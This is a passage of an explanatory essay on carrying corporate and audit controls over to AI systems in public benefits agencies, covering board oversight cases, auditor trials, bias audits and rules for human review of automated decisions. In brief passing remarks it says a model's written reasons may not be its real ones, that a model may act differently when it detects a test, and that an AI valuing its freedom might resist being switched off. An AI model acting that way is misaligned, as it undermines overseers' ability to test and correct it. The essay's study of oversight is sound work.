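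The court was lenient because it feared that judges and juries, who know how a decision turned out and often know little about business, would condemn reasonable decisions that happened to go wrong. It thought this would hurt investors in the long run. It therefore asks whether directors made an honest effort to inform themselves, not whether their judgment was good.

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows that a board can know little about a company even when the company has many controls. Blue Bell Creameries, a large ice cream maker, had a sanitation manual and hired outside auditors and a laboratory to test for contamination, and government inspectors visited regularly. In 2015, listeria bacteria in its ice cream caused an outbreak that killed three people. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce.

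According to the shareholder who sued, the warnings began years earlier. In 2009 a federal inspector saw condensation dripping from a pipe into empty ice cream cartons. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers knew about the results, but the minutes of the board's 2014 meetings don't include them. In September 2014, an executive told the directors that a recent sanitation audit had gone well. The directors first discussed the listeria problem in February 2015, two days after the company began a limited recall.

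The directors pointed to the manual, the audits and the inspections. The court replied that these showed, at best, that managers were nominally following the rules. The board had no committee on food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report problems, although the company made almost nothing but ice cream. The court assumed that the allegations were true and decided only that the lawsuit could continue. The parties later settled for $60 million, and Blue Bell pleaded guilty in 2020 to distributing contaminated food.

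On this account, the tests and inspections worked, because they found the bacteria and the dripping pipes. But the results went to the executives whom the board was supposed to be monitoring, and those executives told the board the good news. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the board had left monitoring to the people who managed the decisions.

Some directors might also have found it hard to act on bad news. The chief executive, Paul Kruse, belonged to the family that had run Blue Bell since 1919, and he also became chairman in 2014. One director, W.J. Rankin, had worked there for 28 years, starting as an assistant to Kruse's father. The Kruse family had led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a college building after Rankin. A lower court considered Rankin independent because he had once voted against Kruse on whether one person should hold both roles. The Supreme Court disagreed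 because it thought suing a friend would be much harder than voting against him.

Such cases are still hard to win after *Marchand*. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments* associates them with egregious facts and an "extreme corporate trauma", such as the opioid crisis. Meeting the duty also doesn't guarantee safety. A board that discussed food safety every quarter but misjudged the danger would probably have met it, even if customers then fell ill.

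### Auditors who don't depend on the company

External auditors might report more truthfully if the companies they audit didn't choose and pay them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired its own auditor. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could audit the same factory for only three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

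Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking all the required measurements at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all of them.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to randomly select about half of 473 plants for a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the researchers paid auditors between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

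The figures below give the share of airborne particle readings that were 75–100% of the legal limit. An auditor who wanted to clear a plant without attracting attention would choose a number in this range.

| | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants they were assigned to than at the plants that hired them, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest people.

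The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which often cut off a plant's electricity or threatened to close it for exceeding the limit more than tenfold, but rarely did so for small violations. Accurate audits changed the plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

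The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when they began paying for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. Higher pay alone would probably have done little, since auditors could have taken the money and kept inventing numbers. The trial lasted only two years, and in a permanent system the engineers might start colluding with the auditors. The researchers tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300.

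Duflo and colleagues think the same conflict of interest exists wherever companies hire their own auditors, and they knew of no market that worked differently. Three former SEC chairmen had supported making companies change their auditors regularly, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act didn't include this. It instead created a body to oversee auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to their clients. Random assignment would need some adjustment for large companies, because a financial auditor takes time to learn a client's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

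### Village roads in Java

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested whether the threat of an audit deters theft. He studied 608 Indonesian villages, each about to build a road with a government grant, typically about $8,800. Villages normally had about a 4% chance of being audited by the central government. Olken randomly chose some villages to be told, before construction started, that auditors would certainly come and would read their findings aloud at a public meeting.

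To find out how much money went missing, he sent engineers to dig holes in the finished roads and measure the sand, rock and gravel. He used local prices and wages to estimate what each road had cost, then compared that with what the village claimed to have spent. He also built four short test roads to learn how much material is lost when nobody steals any.

About 28% of the money was missing where no audit was promised, compared with about 19% where one was. After allowing for differences between engineers and districts, Olken puts the reduction at around eight percentage points. An earlier working paper version of *Monitoring Corruption* concluded that this more than justified the cost of the audits.

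A lot of money still went missing when an audit was certain, which may be because the faults auditors found would rarely support a prosecution. They found faults in 90% of the villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts. Village heads had more to fear from voters. The audits had their largest effect in villages where the head faced re-election within two years, and the share of money missing there fell to about 6%.

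In the audited villages, more of the jobs also went to relatives of the people running the project. The auditors examined the accounts and the road, but not who was related to whom. Olken thinks the officials may have replaced one kind of corruption with another, though the relatives might have been better or more trustworthy workers.

He also tried asking villagers to do the monitoring. Hundreds of written invitations raised attendance by about 40% at the meetings where officials accounted for the money. This made little difference to the total amount missing, although it did reduce the amount missing from wages. Villagers had a personal reason to check that they had been paid, but each could leave checking the gravel to someone else. Anonymous comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, which stopped village leaders from steering the forms to their supporters.

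The Gujarat trial tested controls on factories and their auditors, and the Indonesian trial tested controls on village officials, but neither tested controls on chief executives. In both trials, engineers could also check the paperwork against something physical, such as a chimney or a layer of gravel. It may take ten years to learn whether a chief executive was right to buy a competitor, and even then she can blame a bad result on the economy. She also has more influence over what her supervisors hear than a village head does.

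### What internal-control reports cost

Research on section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley is more directly about executives, but it is weaker evidence because Congress didn't choose at random which companies the law would cover. In a survey of 217 large companies, the first year of compliance cost an average of $4.36 million, compared with the $3.14 million they had expected, according to iTnews' *No joy as SOX costs more than estimated*. That was less than a tenth of 1% of their average revenue of $5 billion.

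The SEC relaxed the requirements in 2007. In December 2008 and January 2009, it studied the results by surveying finance executives at companies that had experience of section 404. The magazine CFO reported that the average cost had been $2.87 million at first, and that companies expected to pay $2.03 million for their next report. Most of the money went to the companies' own staff rather than to auditors. Smaller companies paid less in total but more in proportion to their assets. Participation was voluntary (SEC, 2008), so executives who resented the rules may have been more likely to reply.

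The benefits are harder to measure, because nobody can count the frauds a control prevented. In a later study of whether mid-sized companies still needed an auditor's attestation, SEC staff concluded that section 404 made financial reporting more reliable. They found no specific evidence that the savings from an exemption would justify weaker protection for investors, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC* (2011). The SEC was assessing rules it enforces, though its staff also had access to much of the evidence.

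The economist Peter Iliev reached a less favourable conclusion about small companies in *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010). Companies with less than $75 million in publicly traded shares could delay compliance, so he compared companies just below and just above this limit. Section 404 made companies report their earnings more cautiously, as Congress had hoped, but on balance it reduced the market value of small firms. This doesn't necessarily contradict the SEC's staff, who were considering larger companies after the costs had fallen. Some costs of a control system hardly depend on a company's size, and a company with $70 million of shares has much less to protect than one with $7 billion.

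## Which controls on executives carry over to AI?

Societies rarely let powerful people act unchecked, however able they are. A chief executive with thirty years of good results still needs the board's approval to buy a competitor, and an outside auditor checks the company's accounts. By the same reasoning, an AI that decides hundreds of thousands of benefit claims shouldn't go unchecked, even if it makes fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced.

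The comparison helps answer the complaint that people can't usefully supervise a system that outperforms them. Directors usually know less about the business than the chief executive does, but they can still limit what she may do without permission, compare her results with her promises, and replace her.

Controls on executives catch honest mistakes as well as selfishness, so the comparison with AI doesn't depend on software having selfish motives. A second signature, for example, can stop a payment with an extra zero as well as a stolen one. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) discusses programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. He argues that the usual problem with human agents is motivation, while with AI it is often competence, as when a customer service program gives a wrong answer about a company's policy in an unfamiliar situation. Kolt also notes that profit-seeking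 companies build the most advanced AI agents, so a program with no interests of its own may still put its maker's interests ahead of its user's.

Fama and Jensen's case for separating control from management also applies, since an AI bears none of the financial consequences of its decisions.

The analogy with executives supports human oversight of the whole system much better than human review of each decision, since a board doesn't approve every purchase a company makes. Anyone who wants a person to check each refused claim needs another argument, such as the claimant's right to a hearing.

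### Control by control

| Control on an executive | Counterpart for an AI | Gained or lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending limit | The payment system blocks certain decisions, such as reclaiming more than £500 | The limit applies every time, but many small decisions can add up |
| One person proposes, another approves | The AI proposes and an official approves; one employee edits the code and another releases it | The official may approve everything, and a second copy of the AI may repeat the first one's mistake |
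| Accounts and minutes | A log of each case's data, score, result and software version | Records can be complete and cheap, but a model's written reasons may not be the real ones |
| Independent audit | Outsiders test the system and examine its data | Auditors can rerun old cases and invent new ones, but an update can make their findings out of date |
| Suspension or dismissal | Officials switch the system off or restore an earlier version | It is quick and needs no severance pay, but staff may be unable to take over the work |
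| Bonuses and clawbacks | None for the AI | Financial incentives have to apply to managers and suppliers |
| Reputation | None for the AI | The supplier may still fear losing customers |
| Fines, lawsuits and prison | None for the AI | Liability has to fall on the deployer and its managers |

Limits on authority need some adjustment for AI. The bakery executive could get round her limit by splitting one contract into four, and an AI could do something similar without intending to cheat. If it may reclaim up to £500 without approval, it can still demand £400 from each of 100,000 people, a total of £40 million. An agency therefore needs to limit the number of decisions as well as the size of each. A rule that paused Robodebt at 1,000 debt letters a week would have forced somebody to look at the scheme before it reached 20,000.

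AI's clearest advantage over an executive is in record-keeping, since an executive can hold a private conversation or forget why she chose a supplier. Kolt notes that AI agents can automatically log what they do, and that developers can read the intermediate steps a model writes while working on a problem. He warns that those steps may not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer. An auditor should therefore trust the log to show which payslips the program opened, but not necessarily why it refused the claim.

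The power to suspend a system depends on having something to replace it with. When the Dutch Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse, as the Netherlands Court of Audit reported in *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). An agency that has let its experienced caseworkers go may be unable to switch off faulty software without also stopping people's payments.

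### Who can be punished

The prospect of losing money, reputation or freedom does much to restrain executives. Kolt quotes the lawyers Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that "robots don't necessarily care about money". A developer might try to make an AI care about its own resources, but this would give it a reason to put itself ahead of the people it serves, which is the conflict that bonuses and penalties are meant to manage. An AI that valued its own freedom might resist being switched off.

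Punishment therefore has to fall on people and organisations. Borrowing the law on human agents unchanged could let a deployer reduce its liability by neglecting its software, because a principal is often less liable the less she controls her agent. Kolt prefers another rule from the same body of law, which makes principals liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent. He would divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. For a benefits system, that would usually mean the agency and its supplier, and rarely the official who briefly reviewed the file.

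Fining a public agency may not deter any individual official, since taxpayers pay the fine. Sharma, in *From systems of record to systems of trust*, an opinion piece for the World Economic Forum, wants a named executive to answer for the consequences of what an AI agent does. Kahl similarly argues that under Delaware company law, directors may delegate tasks but not responsibility for the criteria behind the company's decisions. In a benefits agency, a senior manager would then have to answer for the fraud threshold and for how many honest claimants it delays, even if a contractor wrote the code.

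The manager might reply that she couldn't have foreseen what the software would do. Agency law generally limits liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits systems whose behaviour is hard to predict. In many welfare cases the excuse is weak anyway, because anyone can foresee that an untested program will wrongly refuse some claimants, even without knowing which ones.

### Applicants who don't exist

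Researchers have long used invented applicants to test people for discrimination. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with typically white names received about 50% more callbacks than similar ones with typically Black names. But they couldn't send one employer the same résumé twice under different names, so they could measure discrimination only on average.

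An auditor can test software by running the same file twice, changing only the applicant's name or age. In an invented example, she tests 10,000 pairs of files and the result changes in 300 of them, 240 times against the applicant with a foreign name and 60 times in that applicant's favour. The program puts these applicants at a net disadvantage of 1.8 percentage points, and she can study the 300 pairs to find out why. Language models can give different answers to the same file, so she would have to run each one several times.

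In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used this method on 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's age, gender and race to produce 9,450 cases. The company's model at the time tended to favour women and non-white people and to disfavour people over 60. Telling the model that discrimination was illegal greatly reduced these differences. That model is long out of date, but an agency could run the same test on each new version before using it.

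Testing a model with matched applicants shows only the effect of the trait that the auditor changes. If a fraud model isn't given a claimant's nationality, changing it makes no difference to the score. The model might still flag far more migrants because gaps in work history raise the score, and migrants may be more likely to have them. To find this disparity, the auditor has to compare results for real migrants with those for other claimants. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

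### The same mistake everywhere

If 50 officials at an agency each decide 2,000 claims a year, one who misunderstands a rule can make mistakes only in her own 2,000 cases. The same mistake in the agency's software can affect all 100,000. In Robodebt, one bad formula created hundreds of thousands of false debts.

On the other hand, one correction to the software fixes every later decision, as Caputo pointed out. If the agency kept complete records, it can also find everyone the error affected and repay them without waiting for appeals.

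Copies of one AI system are poor checks on each other because they will usually make the same mistake when given the same file. A second human director may notice what the first missed because she has different experience and concerns. Gorbett and colleagues found that even models from different companies share some errors, so an agency that replaces its second official with a second AI loses part of the protection that separation of duties is supposed to give.

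Shared software can also leave a wrongly rejected person with nowhere else to try. Suppose a tenant applies to five landlords, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five wrongly reject her is about 1 in 3 million. If all five instead rely on the same background check, which has a 5% chance of confusing her with somebody else, the chance is 5%. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that employers who all adopt one algorithm can end up with worse hires overall, even if it is more accurate than each employer's own judgment.

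### What Dutch auditors found

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines government spending and performance, has audited public algorithms for several years. In 2022 it tested nine algorithms against a list of basic requirements, and only three met them all. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The office responsible for identity data had outsourced passport photograph checks and couldn't verify for itself that the algorithm judged the photographs correctly, a weakness that could lead to discrimination. Police hadn't checked for bias in a system that predicts where crime will happen. The tax administration's benefits department, which ran the disastrous childcare scheme, still had weak controls over the computer systems behind housing benefit.

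These were mostly faults in management, and a reviewer checking one claim at a time would have found few of them. The minister responsible for digital government promised to act on the findings. But the Court called the responses of the police and the migration service worrying, so the audit didn't guarantee that the faults would be fixed.

Two years later the Court asked 70 government organisations what AI they used. They reported 433 systems, many experimental or already abandoned, according to *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024). Only 5% were in the public algorithm register. The organisations hadn't weighed the risks of more than half, and for 35% of the systems in use, nobody knew whether they were working as hoped. Organisations also assess their own systems' risks, and they have a reason to rate them low because doing so avoids the stricter rules.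 About two-thirds of the systems mainly served internal work such as turning speech into text, so some of these gaps matter less than they appear to.

A 2025 audit describes a fairly well-run system. UWV, the agency that pays Dutch unemployment benefits, uses a program to estimate whether a claimant lost a job through their own fault, which can disqualify them. *Verantwoordingsonderzoek ministerie van SZW*, the Court's yearly audit of the social affairs ministry, checked how UWV managed 55 risks and found most of them under control. Officials found fault in 17% of the cases that the program flagged, about three times the 5.5% they found in a random sample. The other 83% of the people flagged went through an investigation that found nothing against them.

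The Court also found familiar weaknesses. UWV hadn't properly separated the duties of the staff who managed the system, so someone could have changed the algorithm without permission or without anyone noticing. Even after the childcare scandal, UWV tested for indirect discrimination only by age and sex, not yet by race or nationality, though it had started a pilot to work out how to do so.

The Court continues to find faults, and in *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026) it asked for improvements to an algorithm that customs uses in export checks. In October, Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reported that entries in the algorithm register were still incomplete and that algorithms bought from suppliers were a blind spot. Without a full list of its algorithms, a government can't give its auditors a starting point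 equivalent to the ledger and bank statements that a company's accountant can use.

### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects men and women, and people of different races. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The law sets no pass mark, so it lets employers keep using a tool even if the audit finds a large racial gap.

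The law also covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits. They couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer without a published audit might have no such tool or might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool.

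The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection also had trouble telling. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit that called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that DiNapoli's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the department had found one. The sample is small and the violations are only potential, but the difference is too large to blame on a few borderline cases.

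The department struggled most when employers neither disclosed their tools nor published audits, according to the comptroller's newsletter (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). It also handled complaints badly. Better handling would have a limited effect, because applicants often don't know that an AI screened them and so have no reason to complain. A regulator therefore has to look for violations itself, for instance by demanding a list of hiring software from a random selection of large employers. The department has agreed to adopt most of DiNapoli's 13 recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt).

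The city has a similar problem with its own software. A later state audit found that the city relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). City officials replied that their latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That may be progress, but it doesn't show how many tools the report left out. Blue Bell's directors also depended on the people they supervised to tell them about problems.

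Employers or their suppliers usually choose and pay the auditors under Local Law 144, much as Gujarat's factories did before the trial there. New York could assign auditors at random and pay them from a common fund, but this would improve only the audits that take place. The comptroller's findings suggest that the city should first find out who needs an audit.

### Three lines of defence

Many companies divide risk management among three groups. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) proposes the same arrangement for companies that develop AI, and a benefits agency could copy it. The managers who run the claims software would form the first line and be responsible for its risks. Specialists, such as lawyers and statisticians, would form the second line and would help and challenge those managers. Internal auditors, who report to the board, would form the third.

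In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, 75% of those who knew of the model said their organisations used it. But Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence includes a survey of 37 chief auditors in Germany about business units within the same companies. It found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. Critics say that specialists get too close to the managers they should challenge, and that dividing responsibility among several groups can mean no one takes it.

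Schuett also reports the criticism that the model depends on information passing between the lines, and Robodebt illustrates this. The department's lawyers did the second line's job when they warned about income averaging, but the proposal to the cabinet omitted their warning. An internal auditor with direct access to someone outside that group might have made a difference.

In *Board Oversight of AI* (July 2026), Erpenbach argues that a board can follow its procedure well and still end up supervising the wrong thing. It may approve software that summarises documents, and staff may later start using it to rank applicants. Or caseworkers may gradually stop questioning a program meant only to advise them. The paperwork remains in order, but nobody has approved what the software now does. Erpenbach proposes a "functional continuity review", a regular check that the system still has the role,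 risks and influence on decisions that the board examined.

Erpenbach gives no figures on how often this happens, but the problem is plausible and an agency could check for it with little effort. If caseworkers accepted 85% of a program's recommendations in its first month and 99% a year later, someone should find out why. Suppliers update their models often, so a board that reopened its approval after every change would have little time for other work. Instead, staff could rerun a fixed set of old cases after each update and tell the board if the results changed noticeably.

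### Is the AI only a tool?

The comparison with executives may be mistaken. Benefits software has no career and owes nobody a duty, so on this view it is a tool, and the real agent is the agency that owns it, which we should control as we always have. Talking about software as if it were an executive could even help the agency escape blame, a danger Kolt discusses as "computer as scapegoat".

The objection is right that an agency is responsible for what its software does. If the software wrongly stops a woman's benefits, the agency shouldn't be able to claim that the program acted independently. But calling the program a tool doesn't remove the need to control it. Governments inspect lifts and aircraft, which are also tools, and require their owners to keep records and take faulty ones out of service. Robodebt's software was plainly a tool, and claimants would have benefited from every control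 in the upper half of the table.

Newer software also fits the description less well. When Nevada's appeals tool drafts a ruling, it selects which evidence to mention or leave out, and no programmer made those choices in advance. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025) treats AI as both a tool and a coworker, and cites a survey in which 76% of executives saw AI agents more as coworkers. The executives' opinion doesn't settle what an AI is, and some may like the word "coworker" because it makes them sound less responsible. But if a system uses discretion, its owner can't control it with instructions alone and also has to monitor how it carries them out.

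Controlling the owner may also become harder as AI improves. Ferreira and Li model a chief executive who can ask an AI for advice in private. Because she needs her directors' help less, she has less reason to tell them about her problems. To keep her talking, the company appoints a friendlier board, which supervises her less closely. Giving the directors their own AI helps, but in the model it doesn't restore supervision to an efficient level. No one has yet shown that real boards behave this way. If they do, making the chief executive answer for her company's AI will be less effective than it seems, because the directors who are supposed to question her will know less about what she and the AI are doing.

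## Which decisions should a person review?

An agency that audits its software still has to decide which claims its officials will review. They could check every claim, every refusal, the claims the software scores with low confidence, a random sample, or only the refusals that claimants contest. Each rule leaves different mistakes uncorrected, and reviewing more claims can leave more mistakes uncorrected.

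### One caseload, five rules

Suppose software approves 800 claims and refuses 200. It gets 50 of the 1,000 wrong, wrongly approving 30 and wrongly refusing 20. It marks 100 claims as uncertain, including 30 of the 50 it got wrong. Like the reviewers in the earlier break-even example, a reviewer corrects half of the mistakes she sees but wrongly changes 4% of the correct decisions.

| What she reviews | Claims reviewed | Mistakes left, on average | Mistakes she can't reach |
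| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 50 | All of them |
| Every claim | 1,000 | 63 | None, in principle |
| Every refusal | 200 | 47 | Wrongful grants |
| Claims marked uncertain | 100 | 38 | Those the software is sure about |
| A random sample | 100 | 51 | Those outside the sample |
| Contested refusals | 23 | 46 | Wrongful grants and uncontested refusals |

The last row assumes that 23 people contest a refusal and that the software was wrong about 10 of them.

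Among the 100 uncertain claims, she corrects 15 mistakes and adds about 3. Including the 20 mistakes among the other 900 claims, 38 remain. If she also reviews those 900, she corrects 10 more mistakes but adds 35. Wrongful refusals roughly double, from 20 to 41, because most of the correct decisions she could wrongly overturn are approvals.

The table assumes she works equally well under every rule, which makes some rules look worse than they are. With 100 files she would have ten times as long for each as with 1,000, and people who contest a refusal often bring new evidence. Mistakes are also harder to spot when they are rare, which is a problem for an official who checks everything. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

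### When to hand a case over

In 1970, C. K. Chow published the standard rule in computer science for sending only uncertain cases to a person. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) states that, under this rule, a system should hand over a case when the loss it expects from deciding is at least as large as the loss from handing it over. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no decision where a handover is a fifth as bad as a mistake, so the system should decide alone only when it is more than 80% sure.

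Chow's rule charges the same price for every handover, so it ignores how likely the person is to get a particular case right. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper about software that reads payslips and bank statements, adds the reviewer's own errors. Let *q* be the chance that the software is right, *L* the loss from a wrong decision, *c* the cost of a review, and *w* the chance that the decision is still wrong afterwards. Review reduces the expected loss only if:

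*q* < 1 − *w* − *c*/*L*

Suppose a wrong decision does £1,000 of harm, a review costs £50, and 10% of reviewed decisions are still wrong. Officials should review a claim if the software is less than 85% likely to be right. If the harm were £10,000, that threshold would rise only to 89.5%, and it can never pass 90%, because above that the software is more reliable than the reviewer. So high stakes alone don't justify a review, unless the reviewer's mistakes do less harm than the software's.

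The formula treats *w* as a fixed number, but some reviewers are good at the cases that are hard for software, and others are worse at them. In "learning to defer", the system is trained using the person's past decisions as well as its own. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a program that detects skin cancer. It does badly on melanomas without pigment, so by Chow's rule it might pass them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the program should decide despite its low confidence.

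*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that, when only accuracy matters, the system should hand over a case if the person is at least as likely to be right as the system's best answer. This is almost the same as the formula above when reviews are free. The paper also shows why training the software first and adding the handover rule later can be a mistake. In its example, a simple model has to classify two groups, and an expert is excellent with the larger one. A model trained on everyone may not fit either group well, but a model trained together with the handover rule can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. Similarly, benefits software might specialise in wage earners if officials are better with the self-employed.

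This requires a large set of cases with both the official's decision and the right answer, which few benefits offices have. They would also need to retrain the software when experienced staff left. Madras and colleagues suggest that if the human decisions are biased against some group, a less biased program should hand over fewer of that group's cases. That may well protect people in that group, but they would then find it harder than others to have a person review their cases. I would rather the agency dealt with the biased officials.

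### When reviewers run short

An office can rarely review every case that a formula picks out, so it has to choose an order. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that risk alone should not set that order, because some risky cases are a poor use of a reviewer's time. They score each case by multiplying the chance of a mistake by how easily a reviewer could correct it and how much the mistake matters, then dividing by the resources the review requires.

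The researchers tested their formula on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with room to review 144. Whether they ordered the queue by risk alone or by the formula, nearly all 144 reviews went to wrong answers. But ordering by risk alone selected about 43 mistakes that a reviewer could fix from the available evidence, while the formula selected about 102. The researchers planted the mistakes and decided themselves how fixable each type was, so the difference may be smaller in real queues.

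Their queue also left more of the severe mistakes unreviewed. In a benefits office, it would put a case with a missing payslip ahead of a dispute about whether someone's pain stops her working. That uses officials' time well, but the second claimant needs human judgment more.

Sending a case to a person also delays other reviews. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) include the waiting that each handover causes in its penalty. The threshold for handing over a case therefore depends on the backlog, and when the queue is full the AI has to decide. This keeps the total penalty down, at least in their model, which assumes that the experts never make mistakes. But two claimants with identical files could be treated differently because one applied in a busy week. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes a stricter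 approach that seems better suited to welfare. The agency sets its maximum error rates and reviewing capacity in advance, and if no threshold satisfies both, it doesn't let the software decide alone.

American states now have a strong financial reason to choose carefully which cases a person reviews. They have so far paid nothing towards benefits under SNAP, the country's main food aid program. From October 2027, a state will have to pay part of the cost of benefits if its payment error rate is 6% or more. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated ways of choosing cases for a second check before payment. A reviewer can use a risk score to decide which case to open, while a language model could instead flag a specific problem, such as wages that don't match the payslip.

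In the simulation, checking flagged cases first, in order of risk, and then searching the unflagged ones brought error rates below 6% in 26 of 27 high-error jurisdictions. Risk scores alone did so in 25, but the typical reviewing cost was about seven times as high. Flags alone did so in 19. Flags alone weren't enough in Massachusetts because a language model that reads the file can't flag a job the applicant never mentioned.

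These results depend on untested assumptions, including that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its flags would be right. The simulation also assumes that reviewers never change a correct decision to a wrong one, which favors every method. The payment error rate covers only households that receive benefits, so wrongly refusing a family doesn't raise it. The new penalty therefore gives states a strong reason to check payments but very little reason to check refusals. Chohlas-Wood did not measure how the reviews would affect wrongful refusals.

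### When the software is sure and wrong

In the example of 1,000 claims, 20 mistakes lie outside the uncertain group, so a reviewer who sees only that group will miss them. Robodebt's software could not have helped choose cases for review, because it applied the same bad formula to everyone and had no way to flag doubtful results. Gaube and colleagues describe handover as the least demanding form of effective oversight, but a person or system must still detect that the AI has reached its limits.

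Chow's rule works as intended only if the confidence scores are accurate. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns against using it when the scores are inexact estimates, as they nearly always are in practice. Small changes in the scores can also have a large effect on how many cases need review. In one test reported in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), a language model answered maths questions, and its answers needed a score of 0.9 to avoid review. An adjustment lowered the highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, and the share of answers accepted without review fell from 73% to zero. A similar adjustment at an agency could suddenly send most of its cases to officials for review.

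The software may also be more overconfident about some groups than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a model abstain when it is uncertain generally improves average accuracy on the remaining cases but can widen the accuracy gaps between groups. An agency that checked only the average would miss those wider gaps. The method worked better with models that started out equally accurate for every group.

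Experience may not correct the problem either. As Saketos and colleagues point out, the system learns whether it was right only on the cases it sends to experts. If it starts to overestimate its accuracy on some type of claim, it stops sending those claims and never receives the evidence that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm favours review until it has enough evidence, but it assumes that the software's accuracy stays the same, and an update can change that suddenly.

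### What a random sample can find

A random sample includes cases regardless of how confident the software is in its decisions. If a share *p* of decisions is wrong, the chance that *n* random cases include at least one mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one mistake.

The official reviewing the files still has to notice the mistakes. If she spots only half of them, her chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 falls to about 78%, and she needs about 600 files to get back to 95%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which reviewers of briefs for clients sometimes missed a wrong figure. The reviewer corrected the figure in all 20 reviews that included looking up a line that exposed it, and had not looked up such a line in any of the 16 reviews where the error was missed. A sample of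 300 files is therefore of little use if the official reads only the software's summary of each.

The same arithmetic shows how much an agency can conclude from a sample with no mistakes. *Counting the Bandages* gives a rule of thumb for showing that the error rate is below some level, which is to check 3 divided by that level cases and find no mistakes. This takes about 300 cases for 1% and about 3,000 for 0.1%. The cases must also be independent. An agency learns much less from fifty claims by workers at one factory, all with the same style of payslip, than from fifty unrelated claims.

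A random sample can miss a fault that affects few people. For example, if the software mishandles claimants with an unusual pay cycle, and they make up one in 1,000 claimants, a random sample of 300 cases has only a 26% chance of including any of them. An agency that suspects such a fault should sample that group separately.

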